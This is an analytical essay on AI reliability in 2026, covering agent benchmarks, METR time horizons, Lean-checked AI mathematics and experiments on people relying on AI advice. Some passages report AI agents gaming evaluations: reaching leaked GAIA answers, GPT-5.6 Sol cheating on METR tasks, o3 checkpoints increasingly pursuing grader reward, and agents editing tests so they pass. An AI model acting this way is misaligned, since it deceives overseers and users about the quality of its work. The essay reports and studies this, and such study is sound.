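On GAIA, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the questions. The model with the highest overall reliability there kept 77%, falling from 68.5% accuracy to about 53%. Another strong model kept 96%, falling from 73.3% to about 70%. Users can't be expected to know which wording works, so a drop of 15 points is a serious weakness.

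Some of the drop may come from rewordings that changed the meaning of the request. In one published example, "3 checked bags" became three bags in total. That example comes from a different rewording style than the one behind the main results, but GPT-4o could have made similar mistakes there. Still, all the models got the same rewordings, so bad ones don't easily explain why some models lost a quarter of their accuracy and others almost none.

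Broken tools caused much less trouble, with most models scoring close to 1. I'd expect that from such a mild test.

Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, but the published procedure retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls therefore end in an error. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they tested cover only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice.

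### A faulty formula and leaked answers

The first version of the study had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency, which overestimated the variation between runs by 25% when there were five runs. Any task with mixed results then scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. The early scores, which Rabanser and colleagues gave as 30% to 75%, are still informative if read as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

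The Princeton researchers also found that agents could get at the GAIA answers. The file containing each question also contained its answer, and the agent had access to the folder. Some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers closed all three routes. They also fixed a fault that had lowered scores, a missing software component that made agents fail every question with an Excel file.

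The τ-bench tasks had problems too. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Calibration scores rose, since faulty answer keys make a model look overconfident. But with 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy.

After these corrections, and with four newer models added, the researchers still found that accuracy was rising faster than reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

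### Does reliability just follow from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone guarantees consistency only when a model always succeeds, and that current agents are far from that point. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The tracker's figures support the objection more than that reply suggests. Across the 15 models, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with overall reliability, but only 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.53 with discrimination. Those last two are the qualities a company most needs if it wants to know which tasks to hand over. So the reply holds up for those two measures but not very well for the composite score.

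The composite also makes progress look smaller than it is. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most models already score above 0.9 on it, so that third has little room to improve. From the lowest-scoring model to the highest, reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the shortfall from a perfect score drops by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Between the same two models, the error rate drops by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%. Reliability still lags behind accuracy when compared this way, but by much less. About three-quarters of the reliability gap between the two models comes from predictability, and almost none from robustness.

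Rabanser and colleagues expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For that reason, they don't believe a straight-line projection of the trend, which they note would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

Another objection is that variation is often harmless. A writing assistant should not produce the same story every time, and a programmer may not care whether an agent edits the tests or the code first. The researchers agree, and say users can drop any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. Dropping metrics affects the headline score quite a lot, since two-thirds of the consistency component measures how the agent worked and what resources it used, not whether it succeeded. Outcome consistency is the more relevant measure for someone who cares only about results.

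The researchers also accept that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. They tested each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, not commercial products such as Claude Code. Better software might retry failed steps and make the same model more dependable. But setting the temperature to zero may have made some models look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

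### How long a task can an agent finish reliably?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the same gap in another way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length for 80% success. The horizon describes the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works.

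METR fits a curve to each model's results. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is far below the 50% horizon.

The table combines figures from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, with the GPT-5 results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

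| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

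The ratio shows no clear trend, but both horizons have grown quickly. On the fitted curves, the chance of success on a half-hour task rose from about 78% for GPT-5 to about 95% for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. Even so, these results are more hopeful than Princeton's. Agents have become much more dependable at tasks of a given length, but people who give each new model longer tasks will keep seeing the same failure rate.

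An agent with a 50% success rate can still be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that identifies the tasks an agent always completes can use it for those long before its average success rate is acceptable.

Many uses need a success rate above 80%. Extending the curve for Mythos Preview to 99% gives a horizon of between three and four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the extrapolation. It found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so the success rate may hardly rise as tasks get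 shorter within that range.

### How solid the horizons are

The horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so their growth rate is more certain than their length.

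*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a more damaging criticism of the 80% figures. It argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it, so an agent given an ordinary mix would need much shorter tasks to succeed 80% of the time. The post estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If that applied to Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon would be about 20 minutes instead of three hours.

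Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest figure is the most relevant for someone delegating work, because a result obtained by cheating still has to be redone.

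METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from other benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap that large suggests that test results greatly overstate how much real work an agent can finish unaided.

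METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

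## New results in mathematics, software and biology, and how they were checked

A model that is usually wrong can still add to human knowledge if its output goes through a good enough checker. A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a model's output, such as a proof assistant, a test suite, a laboratory assay or a human reviewer. In 2026, models paired with checkers settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, even though the models failed on most of the problems they tried.

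### What a checker adds

Suppose a share q of a model's candidate answers is right, and a checker passes a share s of the right ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

chance that an accepted answer is right = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

If 10% of 1,000 candidates are right, a checker that passes 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones accepts 99 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 99 times in 144, or 69% of the time. The next table varies q and f and keeps s at 99%.

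| Candidates that are right | Wrong candidates that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

The third row is the most worrying. When questions get harder, fewer candidate answers are right, and a checker that worked well enough on easy questions starts to accept mostly wrong answers. A formal proof checker avoids this because it accepts almost no wrong proofs, so nearly everything it accepts is right, however bad the model is. A worse model just takes more computing time to produce each correct proof.

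A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each pass 5% of wrong answers would together pass 0.25%, which raises the 69% to 98%. If both pass the same wrong answers, the figure stays at 69%.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. People or models write definitions, statements and proofs in it, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

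The largest Lean project so far concerns the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof that the list of these groups is complete fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. The company Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the whole proof in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

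The work exposed errors in the human literature. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 more noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for it and took another route, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. The machine check was therefore stricter than decades of expert reading.

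OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 gives a rough idea of how often a strong model succeeds. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases, so full solutions come to about 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so the model can fail often and still be useful.

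Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, and the others depend on human readers to check them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 should not be treated as an error rate, because readers had had only a few days to check the papers.

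In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which are often easier to check than proofs. Counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the past decade.

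### Bugs in the proof checker

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in the kernel. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after someone isolated and reported the bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

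The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because the copy in use was a week old and had a different bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt that second checkers are worth the effort, and says he knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura replies that a false proof had to get past two separate bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have caught it. De Moura's argument seems stronger, because people had found very few serious kernel bugs before 2026, so second checkers had had few chances to catch one. But the episode shows that you can't estimate the chance of both programs failing by multiplying their failure rates when someone can search for a proof that fools both.

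*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine it, so Lean's developers added a version in a second programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

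### Whether the statement says what people meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given formal statement. It can't confirm that the statement is the one people care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the wrong statement can then have a valid proof.

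This is harder to rule out for some theorems than for others. OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines to state and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for trickery. The statement that Axiom proved depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the Xena post's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones. The best evidence that they are correct is that the proof succeeded. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. This argument is fairly convincing for missing groups, but it doesn't rule out a definition so broad that it includes groups that don't belong.

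Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code always covers the main theorem, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

The written proof can also differ from the checked one, so a reader who takes the check as confirmation of the written argument can be misled. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression is 1 and that product is −1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x −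 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, because its lemmas and intermediate arguments could still contain errors.

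In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard (2026), support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

### An algorithm that people had to verify

Most AI-assisted mathematics still depends on people reading the proof. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. In a network whose links each have a numerical weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades.

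Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes a statement by three researchers that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

Software can check a single answer by comparing the cost of each link outside the tree with the costs of the links on the tree's path between the same two points. If no outside link costs less than a link on its path, the tree is optimal. But no number of correct answers shows that the algorithm works on every network, or that it is always fast. That requires a proof, which people had to judge in this case. Simplifying the proof was part of the checking, because errors are easier to find in a short argument.

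The researchers were experts working on a problem they cared about, which is about as good as human review gets. But this kind of review is slow, and although three specialists can review one algorithm this way, they can't review hundreds a week.

### Proteins that a laboratory sorts

In biology, researchers check results by experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how general-purpose models designed new proteins to bind to chosen target molecules. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and a laboratory then tested whether the proteins bound. About 11% did, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

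A tool that fails 89% of the time can still be useful to a laboratory that needs only one working protein, because the laboratory can test many designs. If each design independently had an 11% chance of working, 20 designs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice, designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so a difficult target might need far more than 20.

The 11% is the share of designs that passed the test, which can differ from the share that bind. If, for illustration, the assay detected 99% of real binders but also gave a positive result for 5% of the other designs, only about 6% of the designs would bind, and 43% of the positives would be false. Repeating the test on the positives, preferably with a different method, would remove most of the false ones with little extra work, because few designs are left by then.

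Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine. A protein can bind its target well and still be toxic or break down too quickly in the body, and testing for those problems takes much longer and costs much more than testing for binding.

### Software flaws that outrun repairs

A reported software flaw can be very easy to check. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that the security firm Trail of Bits found in Lean while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean mishandled a program's request for a piece of text at an extremely large position, and the firm used this to make Lean appear to accept a tiny, meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone with an affected version could confirm the bug by running the example, and Lean's developers patched it.

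Few software projects keep up so well with the flaws AI finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, covers a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

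Some of the 4,866 reports may be recent, mistaken or trivial, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. Still, missing updates can't easily explain such a large gap. A maintainer has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. AI can help with all of these steps, but someone has to take responsibility for the change. The number of reports grew much faster than the hours available to deal with them, which is an example of Naito's constraint on review capacity.

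An unrepaired flaw is also worse than an unread proof. Other people with similar models may find the same flaw and use it.

### Output that aims at the checker

The formula treats f, the share of wrong answers that pass, as a fixed property of the checker, but f also depends on the model. Training a model to pass a check rewards wrong answers that pass as much as correct ones, so it can raise f. If f rises from 5% to 20% in the first example, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 69% to 35%.

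Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence of this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it produced. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

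The conflict was artificial, so the experiment can't show how often commercial models do this in ordinary work. But it suggests that more training of this kind can make a model better at satisfying a grader without making it better at what the user wanted. METR's difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on many tasks, suggests the same.

Formal proof is the best defence, because a wrong proof can almost never pass. Breitner has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The statement being proved is the weaker point, because a model that writes both the statement and the proof can pass Lean's check by proving something easier. A person, or at least a separate process, should therefore set the statement before the model writes the proof. Tests for ordinary software need the same separation, since an agent that can edit the tests can make them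 pass without fixing the program.

### Solving without understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that companies treat solutions as the goal, when mathematicians value them mainly as a sign of understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces clarity and understanding rather than theorems by themselves. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes that people who are handed a finished solution miss the hours of working through examples, guessing at lemmas and finding out why they fail.

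In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) partly answers this by arguing that if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they will be able to do all sorts of new things with them. There are signs that mathematicians can understand these ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises one of his own techniques in the AI solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another field.

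This counters the claim that people can learn nothing from AI proofs, but only if they have time to study them. OpenAI released 722 papers in one day, with summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, which should help. Checking proofs by computer doesn't reduce the time people need to understand them.

The objection is much weaker as an argument about reliability. Someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a checked proof without understanding it, just as most engineers use theorems whose proofs they have never read. They do need to understand the proof if they want to adapt the result to a case the theorem doesn't cover.

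### Questions with no cheap checker

Most professional questions have no checker like Lean. A doctor who chooses one treatment never sees how the patient would have done on another, and a company may wait years to see the results of a strategy and never be sure that the strategy caused them. Checking an answer with a second model is quick, but Kim and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest that the second model will miss many of the same mistakes.

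Software can often check part of an answer. It can confirm that a legal memo's quotations match its sources, or recalculate the figures in a business plan. Suppose 80% of a model's recommendations are sound, and half of the unsound ones contain a factual or arithmetical mistake that software catches, while the rest are errors of judgment. Rejecting the ones with mistakes raises the share of sound recommendations from 80% to 89%. That is a valuable improvement, but one in nine accepted recommendations is still unsound. Only a person with relevant expertise has much chance of catching the remaining errors, and even experts miss some.

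## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

Advice from a good model tends to make people more accurate, but they accept some of its errors and reject some of its right answers. Researchers measure how often each happens by giving people problems with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

| | Person follows the advice | Person doesn't follow it |
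| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A doctor whose diagnosis matches the model's may have reached it without help, so a match doesn't prove reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which dealt with this by asking for an answer, showing the advice and then letting people change their minds. About half of the studies used two measures that count only the cases in which good judgment about the advice could change the result:

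relative AI reliance = switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = kept the right answer / all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used both measures with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw an answer with citations from an AI assistant called CORA, and could then revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. These are the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

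| | Ended right | Ended wrong | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 110 | 61 | Relative AI reliance: 64.3% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 31 | 17 | Relative self-reliance: 64.6% |

The two rates are almost equal, but the physicians missed 61 right answers through under-reliance and only 17 through over-reliance, because CORA was usually right when they disagreed with it.

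Simpler measures, such as the switch fraction, can't show this. *Knowing About Knowing* defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which people adopt the system's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how much people rely on a model, and that it is harder to measure whether they should. Researchers also define over-reliance differently. If the person and the model are both wrong from the start and the final answer is wrong, some researchers count it as over-reliance, while the two relative measures exclude it. Over-reliance rates from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

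### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each citation supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others.

When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched in 77% of cases with a seemingly supportive citation and 34% of cases without one. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases with such a citation, compared with 23 of 25 without one.

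The second comparison rests on 48 decisions, and the citations were not randomly assigned. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to read a citation as supporting it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, it is risky to assume that a physician who reads the sources will catch the errors.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In summer 2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had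 planted errors in three of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning at 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both scores are averages over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

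So trained doctors often miss serious errors in advice they are free to ignore. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether advice that is wrong in half the cases is worse than none. Part of the gap between the groups could be because one had useful help with six cases and the other with only three. The trial also had no untrained group, so we don't know how much the course helped.

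Researchers plant errors because a good model makes too few of its own to study with a few dozen doctors. Experiments with planted errors roughly measure the effect of an error, but not how often errors occur. If a model gave bad advice in 5% of cases and each instance lowered the result by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points, and useful advice in the other 95% could easily outweigh it.

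Each error might also do more harm in practice, because a doctor who has just seen fifty good recommendations has much less reason to be suspicious than one who sees three bad ones out of six. But in a real clinic, test results, colleagues and follow-up visits give the doctor more chances to notice a mistake.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can avoid an error by saying so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes how willing people are to do this, in five studies with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the researchers chose them so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would be wrong, which it was almost every time.

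In one study, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the studies, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one study that measured confidence, access to the AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. In the same study, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, which works out to an average loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, for an average loss of about 38 cents, when declining every question would have lost them nothing. In a later study, the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question, but people with AI still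 declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

The fall in accuracy results from how the researchers picked the questions, so it doesn't show how often AI misleads people. The participants didn't know about this selection, and anyone who had found chatbots reliable had reason to believe this one. It is more troubling that people with AI got fewer questions right in total. Some of them must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

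Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, that would often be an improvement, because they would be giving a right answer instead of none.

### Learning which assistant to trust

Experience should correct misplaced trust, but only if people find out when the advice was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. The assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

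When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Trust in the AI tended to be high from the first conversation and to fall only when people saw evidence against it.

Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. Students in a pilot got 47% right, about what guessing would give, so participants could rarely spot a bad argument unaided. Experts working in their own field should do better. But the result suggests that people learn little from long use of a model when they seldom find out whether it was right. A programmer whose code crashes gets feedback within seconds, whereas a lawyer may wait years to learn that a contract clause was faulty, if anyone ever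 tests it.

### Reading confidence from the wording

Most chatbots don't display a probability with each answer, so people judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these judgments with the models' internal probabilities. The researchers showed 301 participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

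The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked at explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", and kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's judgments became better calibrated, and they were better able to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer even when they rightly doubted the model's. A confidence signal is much more useful to someone who can look up the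 answer or ask an expert.

These models are old, and current ones may express uncertainty in different words. The result about length will probably hold up best because it concerns how people read.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

People who ask a chatbot about symptoms have to decide what to tell it, whereas a test on written cases normally gives the chatbot the details. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to handle as though they were at home. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they liked, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

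| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, and was significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The bigger problem was that participants then failed to include the right suggestion in their final answers. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants were barely better than chance at choosing among them, as 39% of the conditions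 they finally listed were correct.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Newer models might ask better questions and give clearer advice, which could raise these figures a lot. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache knows more about it and cares more about the answer. Bean and colleagues' lasting finding is that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people would do.

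### Whether explanations help

An explanation should let an expert find the flaw in a bad recommendation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when it was wrong. It gives ranges because the rate varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

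| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

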